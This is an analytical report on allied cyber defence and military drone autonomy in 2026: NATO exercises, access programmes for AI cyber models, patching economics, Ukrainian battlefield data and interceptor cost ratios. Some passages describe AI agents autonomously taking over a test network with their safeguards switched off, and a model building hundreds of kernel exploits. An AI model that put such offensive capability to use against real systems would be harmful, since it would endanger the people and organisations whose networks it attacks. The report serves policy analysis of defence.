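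Many of the networks that need monitoring are civilian. NATO increasingly depends on civilian and commercial networks outside its control to communicate and move forces, according to *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026), a Brussels Times report from the alliance's annual cyberdefence conference. NATO's top cyber official, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, told the conference that preparations should include realistic practice in sharing information and sending extra help. The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act covers part of this by supporting member states in preparing for attacks and detecting them, according to the EU's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But civilian operators such as power companies can share information only if they have installed monitoring.

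### Practising together

NATO countries rehearse this work in large exercises, which included AI agents in 2026. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution, held Crossed Swords in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). Participants built AI agents with OpenAI's models, deployed them and assessed their performance, with an emphasis on human oversight.

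NATO's Crossed Swords exercise trains people in offensive operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). Defenders have long learned by attacking practice networks, and an agent that can break into one can show its owner what to repair. But an allied force that learns to build such agents could also use that skill against others, and a rival can't reliably tell whether the training was for defence or attack.

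NATO's own defensive exercise, Cyber Coalition, took place in Estonia from 27 November to 4 December. Participants practised identifying malicious activity, judging its effect on operations, coordinating a response and restoring the affected systems. They responded to attacks on their own countries' digital systems, rather than those of invented countries as in previous years. In the scenario, an unnamed enemy tried to disable energy, aviation and rail networks in eastern Europe and the Balkans. The enemy's methods imitated those of Russian intelligence, though the scenario didn't mention Russia. Ukrainian specialists also took part in the exercise. Using real countries probably makes the practice more useful, because each team has to find out which of its country's railways and power companies it would need to call.

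Press reports described this as NATO's largest cyber exercise ever, but counts of its participants vary. NATO's press service counted about 1,300 cyber defenders from 29 allies as well as participants from partner countries, according to *НАТО провела крупнейшие в своей истории киберучения* (Николаев, 2026), while the Financial Times put the total at more than 1,800 military and civilian specialists. The 2025 exercise already had over 1,300 participants, according to USEUCOM. The CCDCOE's Locked Shields exercise was larger than both, with more than 4,000 defenders from 41 countries in 2026, according to *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (CCDCOE, 2026).

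These numbers are evidence that allied specialists know one another and have practised passing warnings along, which is very useful in an emergency, but they are poor evidence of whether AI agents help. To judge that, the organisers would have to run the same attack against teams with and without agents and compare how long each took to notice it.

### Who gets to use the best models

A model that can find flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and their requests may look the same. AI companies have therefore begun to check who users are before granting access to their strongest cyber models.

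In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities by itself, some of them in code decades old. CERT-EU reports that in one test on the Firefox browser, the model built working attacks 181 times and its predecessor twice. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, let twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure use it for defensive work only. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

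OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which gives vetted defenders access to its cyber models for authorised work. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity and testing fixes among the uses. NCIA, NATO's technology agency, provides the models to the alliance's core institutions, which have used them heavily. ENISA, France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI and national agencies in Germany and Poland also have access, and Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure.

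NATO, the EU and several governments use Daybreak as separate customers of OpenAI, rather than owning it jointly as allies do the AWACS fleet. An ally that isn't a customer benefits when the others repair flaws, but it can't use the model to search its own software. OpenAI's partner programme also lets security companies build these capabilities into their products, so a smaller country might get them by buying ordinary security software. All of these arrangements depend on OpenAI, and the US government may limit what allies can use.

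NATO's yearly spending on cyberdefence has risen tenfold, from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026). DiMolfetta and Konkel report in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (2026) that the alliance is working with OpenAI, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and ESET, and that it uses AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Allies pay for most of their cyberdefence out of national budgets, so NATO's spending is only part of the total.

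### What attackers can do with the same tools

The best recent evidence of what AI can do to a well-built network comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It worked with the American company SpecterOps to build a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security. The institute did not deliberately add any weaknesses for the AI agents to exploit. It gave each agent a connection to the network but no account on it, told the agent to take control of the research section, and then did not intervene.

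*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier tests.

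The institute lists many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's Windows protections. A configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than the institute intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. But the agents could have done better with improved supporting software, a bigger budget or a human adviser.

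For allies, the most important caveat is that the network had no security team and no AI responding to alarms, although its machines had automated protection. An attack lasting 15 hours gives defenders a fair chance to notice it and cut off the affected machines. The test is strong evidence that a carefully built network can't keep these models out by itself, but it is still unknown how the models would do against a good monitoring team.

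The same AI run can produce both attacks and repairs. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model to build 948 working attacks on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on a large share of the world's servers. Each attack would give an intruder full control of a machine. The model also wrote a patch for each flaw. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per attack. Any serious intelligence agency could afford that, and an attacker with the same model could build the attacks without writing the patches.

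Real attacks are also increasing. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Many of these attackers use cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. DiMolfetta and Konkel report that officials in the United States and Canada are dealing with intrusions that involved AI.

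More reassuringly, VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered by AI, or 1.3 per cent. Discovery by AI doesn't seem to lead quickly to a wave of attacks. But the count includes only detected attacks, and it leaves out flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves. Attackers also ignore most published flaws, whoever finds them, because they need only a few that work.

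### Why patching is the bottleneck

Attackers are quick to exploit the flaws they do use. According to Google figures cited by CERT-EU, attackers in 2018 took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. The latest estimate is minus seven days, meaning attacks now begin, on average, a week before the patch comes out. This average covers only exploited flaws, so it is consistent with VulnCheck's finding that attackers leave most flaws alone. Defenders can't tell in advance which few flaws attackers will exploit, so they have to repair a great many quickly.

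Organisations typically take 30 to 60 days to install a patch, according to CERT-EU, because they have to test it, introduce it in stages and plan how to undo it. Mirko Zorz (2026) reports in *EU cyber scores look healthy* that ENISA surveyed companies that manage IT systems for others and found that 45 per cent had taken more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, while 43 per cent had carried out no security assessment in a full year. When one of these companies is slow to patch, it exposes all its customers, which may well include a ministry.

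National scores can hide this. ENISA also scores each EU member on its cybersecurity policies and practices, and the average in 2026 was a respectable 71.53 out of 100, with no country below 40. But a government with an excellent strategy may still rely on an email provider that is three months behind on patches.

AI may lengthen the queue of known flaws waiting to be repaired. It cuts the time to find a flaw from days to hours, and the AI Cyber Challenge teams found 54 flaws in four hours. But people still have to decide which reports are real and which are urgent, agree on disclosure with the maintainer and install the fix. If an organisation can repair ten serious flaws a month and AI finds thirty, its backlog grows by twenty every month. Those flaws would have existed anyway, but more people now know about them.

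The weakest-link rule makes slow patching worse for a large alliance. If each of 32 allies independently has a 90 per cent chance of installing an urgent patch within a week, the chance that all of them do so is 0.9 to the power of 32, or about 3 per cent. If each ally's chance rises to 99 per cent, the combined chance is still only about 72 per cent.

An organisation can reduce its exposure while it tests a patch by blocking the kind of traffic that would reach the flaw or by restricting who can use the program. CERT-EU says that shared security services that filter internet traffic can update their rules for many customers within hours. Such services are among the more promising things for allies to pool, since a single team could protect dozens of ministries at once. However, filtering does not stop intruders who are already inside or attacks that bypass the filter.

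### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

According to CERT-EU, an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and loses little if an attempt fails, while defenders have to check every finding and repair each flaw correctly, because a mistake can take down their own systems. It adds that attackers can remove the safeguards from open models, whose weights anyone can download. CERT-EU thinks these models are catching up with the best closed ones, though perhaps more slowly in the most advanced kinds of attack.

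Defenders, however, can read their own source code and search it for flaws before they release the software. Programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak give them access to the best models, while most attackers have only weaker ones. A repair is also permanent once everyone has installed it. CERT-EU expects a painful period of emergency patches, followed by software with fewer flaws, because much of what AI is finding now results from decades of underinvestment.

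This optimism depends on whether defenders find the same flaws that attackers would have found. The Echo study suggests that different models find different flaws, in which case defenders could repair hundreds and barely hinder an attacker who uses another model. Allies therefore have a strong reason to search with several models, including the open ones that attackers are likely to use. The optimism also depends on whether programmers, who increasingly write code with AI, introduce new flaws more slowly than defenders remove old ones.

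In the short run, AI probably favours attackers where organisations patch slowly, and defenders where a competent team already has access to the best models and can install fixes within days. NATO has members of both kinds, and the gap between them may well widen. That would hurt the well-defended members too, because the security of connected networks depends on the least protected one.

### When an automated repair breaks a shared system

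ENISA expects that some providers of critical services may have to let software install patches without waiting for approval, because their approval procedures take too long. It also warns that automated updates can break systems, and that checking patches written by AI may itself become a bottleneck, especially for smaller organisations.

A bad update can do as much harm as a serious attack. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty human-written update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. The company withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but computers that had already crashed couldn't fetch the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

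Whether to install a patch at once or test it first is a trade-off between two risks. Let p be the chance per day that an intruder uses the flaw, d the number of days that testing takes, and L the damage from an intrusion. Let q be the chance that the untested patch breaks the system, and C the cost of the outage. As long as p is small, installing at once is better if

p × d × L > q × C.

Suppose the daily risk of an intrusion through an unpatched flaw is 0.1 per cent, testing the patch takes 30 days and an intrusion would cost $50 million. Waiting for the test then has an expected cost of about $1.5 million. If the patch has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $10 million outage, installing it at once has an expected cost of $200,000, so it is better not to wait. But suppose many allies depend on the system, perhaps for their common picture of the airspace, and an outage would cost $200 million.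 Installing at once then has an expected cost of $4 million, and it is better to test first. An intrusion into a shared system would cost more too, so testing first isn't always better. An outage might also do far more damage in a crisis than in peacetime, and an enemy could time an attack to force allies to make this choice during one.

Allies can shorten the testing by dividing it. If Norway has run a patch for a week without trouble, Denmark can reasonably skip some of its own checks, provided the two countries use the software in similar ways. Operators can also install a patch on a few machines first and extend it to the rest only if those keep working. In a shared system, they should start with machines the alliance could do without for a day. They should also keep the old version ready to run, preferably somewhere the automated repair system can't reach.

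A channel that automatically installs software on every ally's machines is also an attractive target. In 2020 the United States discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to network software made by the American company SolarWinds, and that several US government departments had installed it. An intruder who took over an allied repair system could send malicious code to all its members at once. Digital signatures help because they let each machine check that a patch comes from the maintainer, but SolarWinds had unknowingly signed the malicious update itself. Allies could therefore require a second team, using a different model, to examine each patch before release, and accept a delay of some hours.

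## Autonomous drones: what they can do and how allies build them together

An ally can send copies of a software patch to every other ally for almost nothing, but each drone has to be manufactured, and armies use them up very fast. Molloy reports in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, that Ukraine's forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025.

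The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers through goggles that show its camera view. The pilot needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) attributes most failed missions to this weakness. Some drones avoid jamming by replacing the radio link with a thin glass fibre that trails back to the pilot, but the fibre adds weight and can snag. The alternative is a drone that flies itself for part of the flight.

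### What a drone can do by itself

A drone may navigate by itself, follow a target that a person has chosen, choose its own target, or coordinate with other drones. It can do any of these without the rest, and in 2026 some are routine while others are still experimental.

Satellite navigation signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter can jam them. Drones get round this by matching terrain. The crew loads pictures of the route before launch. In flight, software picks out features such as a road junction or a bend in a river, finds the same arrangement in the stored pictures and works out the drone's position. Ukraine uses this method near the front and deep inside Russia. On long-range missions, an operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map, then the onboard computer takes over for the approach, according to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan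 Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Matching can fail when there is snow on the ground, and it is difficult over open water, which has few features.

Drones also regularly use software to follow a chosen target in the last stretch of flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps it in the centre of the picture and steers towards it, even if the radio link drops. The British military broadcaster Forces News puts this stretch at the last 500 metres. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that short-range FPV drones in Ukraine got the technology on a large scale in 2025, and fixed-wing drones hitting supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front got it in 2026.

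Two years earlier the same function was unreliable. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* recounts that in footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Part of the difficulty is that the camera captures little detail. In the image from a thermal camera 640 pixels wide with a 40-degree field of view, an aircraft with a 2.5-metre wingspan spans about four pixels at 500 metres and about 22 at 100 metres. Better optics help, but good thermal cameras are expensive and are usually lost with the drone.

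Hitting a drone in flight is harder than hitting a truck, and AI guidance is newer for this task. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, propeller-driven attack drones of Iranian design. Varenikova (2026) reported for the New York Times that Ukraine's interceptor drones made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026. That is a small number, given that Russia launched an average of more than 200 drones a day in March.

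Drones that choose their own targets are mostly still in trials. Ukraine's defence ministry says one common use of its AI models is to send a drone into an area to find a target by itself and act on its instructions. But more than a dozen developers, drone makers and analysts interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* in spring 2026 said nobody had a reliable system that navigates, finds, selects and strikes without a person. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones did this in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Both accounts could be true, since a drone can succeed in one test without being reliable enough for general use.

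By the ministry's own figures, its software detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in live drone video, which might make a commander hesitate. One officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. The 70 per cent figure also excludes false alarms. These are more dangerous in a drone that chooses its own targets, because it could kill a farmer after mistaking his tractor for a tank, whereas missing a tank only wastes a flight. Ukrainian and Russian units both drive T-72 tanks, so a drone that correctly recognises the type may still attack the wrong side. An alliance with equipment from 32 countries would face more of these cases. Whether the law and commanders should allow such a drone to strike is a separate question.

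Drones that coordinate with each other are in use on a small scale. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that operations usually involved three drones and sometimes as many as eight, with tests of up to 25. Larger groups are harder to coordinate, partly because the number of messages grows faster than the number of drones. If each drone sends its position to every other, three drones exchange 6 messages per update, 25 exchange 600 and 100 exchange 9,900. Ukraine's drones at one stage overloaded their own network in this way.

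Accounts differ on how common drone swarms are, mainly because people define "swarm" differently. The Ukrainian-US company Swarmer says its technology has flown more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Yet the head of Ukraine's military AI centre, quoted in Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality*, says drone swarms are "currently in the testing phase". Swarmer's software can send several drones to an area by itself, but human pilots then take over to attack. Swarmer uses "swarm" only for groups in which each drone has full information about the others and makes its own decisions, without a leader. In a British trial in Wales, eight drones came closer to that. Two scouted ahead while the rest tracked targets, and a person's only role was to approve the strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer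 drone swarm* (2026). British companies had developed the system in four months.

### Why combat footage matters

To train a model to recognise tanks, people draw a box around each tank in thousands of video frames. The model then predicts where the tanks are, and the training program compares the predictions with the boxes and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model can find tanks in frames it was not trained on, if they resemble the training frames. A model trained on clear pictures from a test range will do badly with a half-burnt vehicle under a net in the rain.

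Armies at peace have few pictures of that kind. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that American and Israeli combat data comes largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents, so it can't replace footage of two large armies fighting with drones. Ukraine's footage also shows how targets try to escape, and Ukraine records aircraft sounds and Russian jamming patterns. More than 9,000 of its drones are in the air, collecting many terabytes a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026).

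Raw video is of limited use, however. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning the data, along with training the model, was "the most expensive and time consuming part" of the work, and that good labels mattered far more than a good model. Each task also needs its own examples, so an ally that wants to stop Shaheds may get little from a huge archive of tank footage. Spotting a Shahed several kilometres away is a different problem from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres, and a thermal camera at night produces different images from a daylight camera.

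On 12 March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that allies could train drone software on Ukraine's battlefield data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The ministry's platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta, the system Ukrainian forces use to share a picture of the battlefield. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft, including Shahed drones.

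Partners can train models on the footage but can't take it away. *Ukraine grants partners access to battlefield data for AI training* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026) describes a platform where they train without direct access to sensitive databases. A company probably runs its training program on Ukraine's platform and takes away the finished model. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, sets out who may apply. A company must not own a business in Russia, be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory, and its owners and managers must have no ties to Russia. Companies that pass the review sign a licence with the ministry. A cabinet resolution from the same month contains the full terms.

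These restrictions protect secrets, since a video can reveal where a unit was and how it fights. They also help Ukraine bargain. If it handed over the archive all at once, its partners would have less reason to keep helping. Because the war keeps producing new footage, a partner that leaves loses the updates its models need. Steckler and Winter-Levy see this as a way for a weaker country to give its partners a reason not to abandon it, though they doubt that Ukraine could credibly threaten to cut off a partner it depends on. Ukraine also can't take back a model that a partner has already trained. The footage will lose value as tactics change, and artificial training images are improving.

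### What the UK–Ukraine partnership adds

Germany and Ukraine agreed in April 2026 on German access to data from Delta and other Ukrainian systems, according to The Record's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026). On 24 August Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs, under an AI partnership that President Volodymyr Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed in Kyiv. In return, Britain offers Ukraine its universities, researchers and technology companies.

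The early projects are modest and have little to do with attack drones. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* names three British start-ups taking part in pilots. The first project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect people approaching a military base, and a trial is about to start at a British site. Another will explore low-power AI chips. These could matter a good deal for drones, because a processor that uses more power needs a heavier battery, which leaves less room for explosives or fuel. The announcement gives no budget or deadlines.

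Britain may later use the data for more sensitive purposes. A defence source told the publisher Janes that Britain was considering "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). For now, the partnership mainly gives British companies access to an archive they could not build themselves. The partnership's value will depend on whether Ukrainian units get anything useful in return, and how soon.

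An earlier agreement, which the two governments signed in June 2025, dealt more directly with manufacturing. Under the three-year deal, Ukraine sends data on its drones to British factories. One reason to keep sending data is that Ukrainian drone designs reportedly change every six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three-year drone technology pact*.

### Building drones together

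In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones. By 2025, according to Molloy, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. No NATO country has built a comparable industry, so the allies have more to learn from Ukraine about production than Ukraine has to learn from them.

The simplest way for allies to build drones together is to place a joint order. At the Ankara summit, NATO's procurement agency awarded a contract worth "hundreds of millions of dollars" for surveillance drones for allied countries, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NATO to create C-UAS marketplace as allies announce USD 40 billion investment*. A large order gives the manufacturer a reason to expand, and the buyers end up with the same spare parts and training. But they have to agree on one design first, and each may want the factory in its own country.

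A licence lets one country build another's design. The UK government's *UK-Ukraine joint statement* of March 2026 describes an agreement that lets British factories make the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone. A factory in Britain is much harder for Russia to bomb than one in Ukraine. Licences can also let Ukraine build its allies' weapons. Britain will let the missile maker MBDA release classified information about British components of the SCALP long-range missile so that Ukraine can set up assembly lines. President Trump said in Ankara that he was ready to license production of Patriot air defence missiles in Ukraine, though Gisclon (2026), in *Assessing Ankara*, questions whether that would be possible in wartime.

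Allies can also build different drones that work together if they agree on common interfaces (plugs, power supplies and message formats). A Polish radar can then send a target's position straight to a British interceptor, and an engineer can replace a camera without redesigning the aircraft. Ukraine began with so many incompatible types that people spoke of a "zoo of drones", and Molloy describes its industry as now moving towards standard, modular designs. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies sell navigation and target recognition as separate software that fits several kinds of drone. This approach would suit an alliance well because members could share the software, which is the cheapest part to copy, while keeping their own factories and the jobs that go with them.

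Drones assembled in Europe still depend on China, whose companies make most of the world's small batteries and most of the magnets inside electric motors. Ukraine's 4.5 million quadcopters would have needed about 18 million motors in 2025. Its manufacturers have tried to replace Chinese products, for example by switching from the Mavic, made by the Chinese company DJI, to a Ukrainian equivalent nicknamed the Shmavik. They also 3D-print parts they used to import. These steps have reduced the dependence but not ended it, and China has repeatedly restricted exports of critical minerals for political purposes. A joint order for motors or magnets might do more for allied security than another joint order for finished drones, because few countries could justify building a motor or magnet factory alone.

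The computing parts have different origins. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 AI-related components from recovered Russian drones and traced more than half to US-based companies and less than 9 per cent to China. Most were ordinary commercial electronics. These findings are reassuring about allied access to processors, but they also show how hard it is to keep processors from an enemy. Most of the developers Euromaidan Press interviewed use the Raspberry Pi, a small computer that schools and hobbyists buy.

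### What the joint programmes have delivered

The defence ministers of France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom launched LEAP (Low-Cost Effectors and Autonomous Platforms) in Krakow on 20 February 2026. "Effector" is a military term for anything that destroys or disables a target. Their joint statement, in the Polish government's *Strengthening allied relations and the will to act within the E5 Group* (2026), commits them to cooperate on developing and buying cheap weapons and autonomous vehicles. Each country promised millions, according to Agence Europe's *E5 announces launch of an initiative for low-cost effectors*. Reuters' *Europe's main military powers to develop low-cost air-defence systems* (2026) reports that ministers wanted production within 12 months.

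Britain awarded the first contracts in July, giving three companies £3.16 million to develop interceptors and test them later in the year, according to the UK government's *UK leads Europe with contracts for low-cost air defence systems*. Each of the five countries runs its own competition before a joint phase picks designs that all of them could produce in quantity. Großwald's *Britain Places the First LEAP Contracts* (2026) sensibly describes the award as buying three options rather than a weapon. Acting alone was much faster, at least for a country with a suitable manufacturer. Britain had already ordered a substantial number of another interceptor, Skyhammer, in April 2026, with deliveries expected from May, according to FW MAG's *UK MoD awards 3 companies for work on low-cost drone interceptors*.

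NATO's Drone Edge, the package announced at Ankara, is nominally far larger. Members agreed to invest $40 billion, or about $8 billion a year, which appears to be the total of what allies plan to spend rather than a common fund. They also plan to increase the number of drone operators they train fivefold by the end of 2027, but NATO gives no starting figure, so outsiders can't check whether they meet the goal.

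The counter-drone marketplace, which NATO opened on 5 November 2026, is the part of Drone Edge that already exists. NCIA held the competition and signed framework contracts that fix the terms in advance, so an ally can order from the catalogue without running its own tender. The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026) lists 16 systems from five companies, 18-month contracts and €3.1 million for further tests.

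*Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026) sets out four standard situations, and each system fits one of them: a single site, an area up to 3 kilometres across, a 20-kilometre stretch of border, or a convoy up to 300 metres long moving at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Standard situations let a buyer compare products whose claims would otherwise not be comparable. NATO's land border with Russia is roughly 2,500 kilometres long, so covering it would take about 125 of the border systems, in addition to any needed to protect cities and airfields.

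A catalogue can shorten the paperwork to a day, but factories still need longer to deliver. Nexithon Technologies' *A 2024 Startup Took Six of NATO's Sixteen Counter-Drone Lots* (2026) says that no ally had placed an order by 27 November. Three weeks is too short to call that a failure. The article also says that Alta Ares, a French company founded in 2024, won six of the 16 places in the catalogue, more than any other supplier, including the American arms maker Northrop Grumman. New companies can evidently get in more easily than they could in older NATO programmes.

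The EU mostly contributes money. Its SAFE scheme offers governments up to €150 billion in loans for arms, including drones, and favours joint purchases. A separate €90 billion loan supports Ukraine, and British companies may compete for contracts under it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister secures Ukraine defence deal backing British jobs and industry* (2026). Loans like these could pay for co-production on a much larger scale than LEAP has so far.

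The AUKUS undersea project in the Indo-Pacific is not due to deliver until 2027, so a better test is Replicator, which the United States launched in 2023 to deter China by fielding thousands of drones within two years. Steckler and Winter-Levy report that it delivered only hundreds. Replicator had one customer and a budget of around $1 billion, so its shortfall is a warning for programmes that have to satisfy several governments.

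| Programme | Money | Output by late 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP (five European countries) | £3.16 million in the first contracts | Three interceptor designs in development | First project due by 2027 |
| Drone Edge (NATO members) | Over $40 billion planned, mostly national spending | Marketplace open | Spending to 2031, training goal for end of 2027 |
| NATO counter-drone marketplace | €3.1 million for tests | 16 systems on offer, no reported orders | Contracts run for 18 months |
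| EU loans | Up to €150 billion (SAFE) and €90 billion (Ukraine), for all kinds of arms | Finance rather than drones | Vary by purchase |
| Ukraine's own industry | National budget and foreign aid | 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025 | Already in production |
| Replicator (US, for the Indo-Pacific) | About $1 billion | Hundreds of drones instead of thousands | Missed its 2025 target |

### What it costs to shoot down a drone

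In September 2025 around 20 Russian drones flew into Poland. Polish and allied fighter jets shot some down, and others crashed in the countryside. The Independent's *5 European nations pledge millions to use Ukrainian know-how* contrasts the multimillion-dollar jets with drones that cost thousands. The drones did no serious harm, but allies could not afford to respond this way every day.

The comparison needs more than two price tags, because some shots miss. If an interceptor costs c and hits with probability p, the average cost of destroying one drone is c ÷ p. Dividing by the price of the attacking drone, a, gives the exchange ratio:

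exchange ratio = (c ÷ p) ÷ a.

A value above 1 means the defender spends more than the attacker. The prices and hit rates in the table are illustrative, except for $750,000, which is the price ceiling the Pentagon has set for a new interceptor, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Pentagon awards contract in race to field cheaper interceptors, missiles*. The last column replaces the $30,000 attack drone with a $5,000 decoy, which carries no explosives and is meant to draw fire.

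| Defence | Cost per shot | Hit rate | Cost per kill | Ratio against a $30,000 drone | Ratio against a $5,000 decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence missile | $1,000,000 | 90% | $1,111,000 | 37 | 222 |
| Missile at the Pentagon's price ceiling | $750,000 | 90% | $833,000 | 28 | 167 |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | 50% | $6,000 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Same interceptor, harder target | $3,000 | 10% | $30,000 | 1 | 6 |

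The missile is poor value against any drone, and cutting its price by a quarter hardly helps. The Pentagon, though, wants the new weapon for use against ballistic missiles, which cost far more than drones. The interceptor drone is good value against a Shahed-like target even though it misses half the time. It loses that advantage against a target fast or nimble enough to cut its hit rate to 10 per cent. Using it to shoot down a cheap decoy also costs slightly more than the decoy itself, so software that can tell decoys from attack drones may save more money than a cheaper interceptor.

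At the March rate of 200 drones a day, the attacker would spend $6 million a day at these prices. Stopping every drone would cost $1.2 million a day with interceptors or $222 million a day with missiles. The missiles would use up a year's worth of Drone Edge spending in 36 days. Steckler and Winter-Levy report that the United States has been firing million-dollar missiles at drones in the Middle East, while Ukraine makes thousands of interceptors at a fraction of the price. Cheap interceptors look essential for any ally that expects large and repeated attacks. Russia can make the same calculation, and it can also build cheap weapons in quantity.

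### Where the calculation falls short

Even with a bad exchange ratio, a shot is worth firing when p × D is greater than c, where D is the damage the drone would otherwise be expected to do. With the figures above, a missile is worth firing if D exceeds about $1.1 million. A drone heading for a power station or a block of flats would easily exceed that, unlike one heading for a field, but radar operators usually can't tell where a drone is heading until late.

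A missile's price also understates the loss from firing it in war, because a replacement may take years to arrive. Gisclon notes that the United States used almost half its Patriot missiles within months of going to war with Iran. A Patriot fired at a drone is no longer available to stop a ballistic missile, which an interceptor drone can't do. Allies need both weapons, with enough cheap interceptor drones to save the expensive missiles for the targets that require them.

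The cost c also excludes the radar that finds the target and the crew that launches the interceptor. Suppose a site costs $5 million. If it destroys 100 drones in its lifetime, that adds $50,000 to the cost of destroying each one, and the exchange ratio rises from 0.2 to nearly 1.9. If it destroys 1,000, the ratio is under 0.4. Defending a border that few drones cross is therefore expensive per drone destroyed, even with cheap interceptors. Pooling radar helps because one country's radar can often warn its neighbour too, so neither has to pay for full coverage.

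Early detection also greatly reduces the number of interceptors needed. With a 50 per cent hit rate, a defender needs up to seven interceptors to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping a drone. If there is time to launch them one after another, it will use only about two on average. If the drone is already close and the defender must launch all seven at once, they cost $21,000 and the ratio is 0.7. That is still below 1, but 50 incoming drones would then require 350 interceptors in the right place.

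Hit rates measured in good conditions are also a poor guide to performance in bad ones. Developers quoted in The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* warn that their software still behaves differently depending on weather, visibility and electromagnetic interference. Allies who tested a system over Latvia in clear summer weather would learn fairly little about how it performs on a foggy December night. An interceptor that steers itself in the last stretch is hard to jam at that point, but it usually needs a radio link or a satellite position to get there. The enemy can also change how a target looks. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airfields in 2025, Russian crews repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them, apparently so that recognition software would fail to match them with its training pictures.

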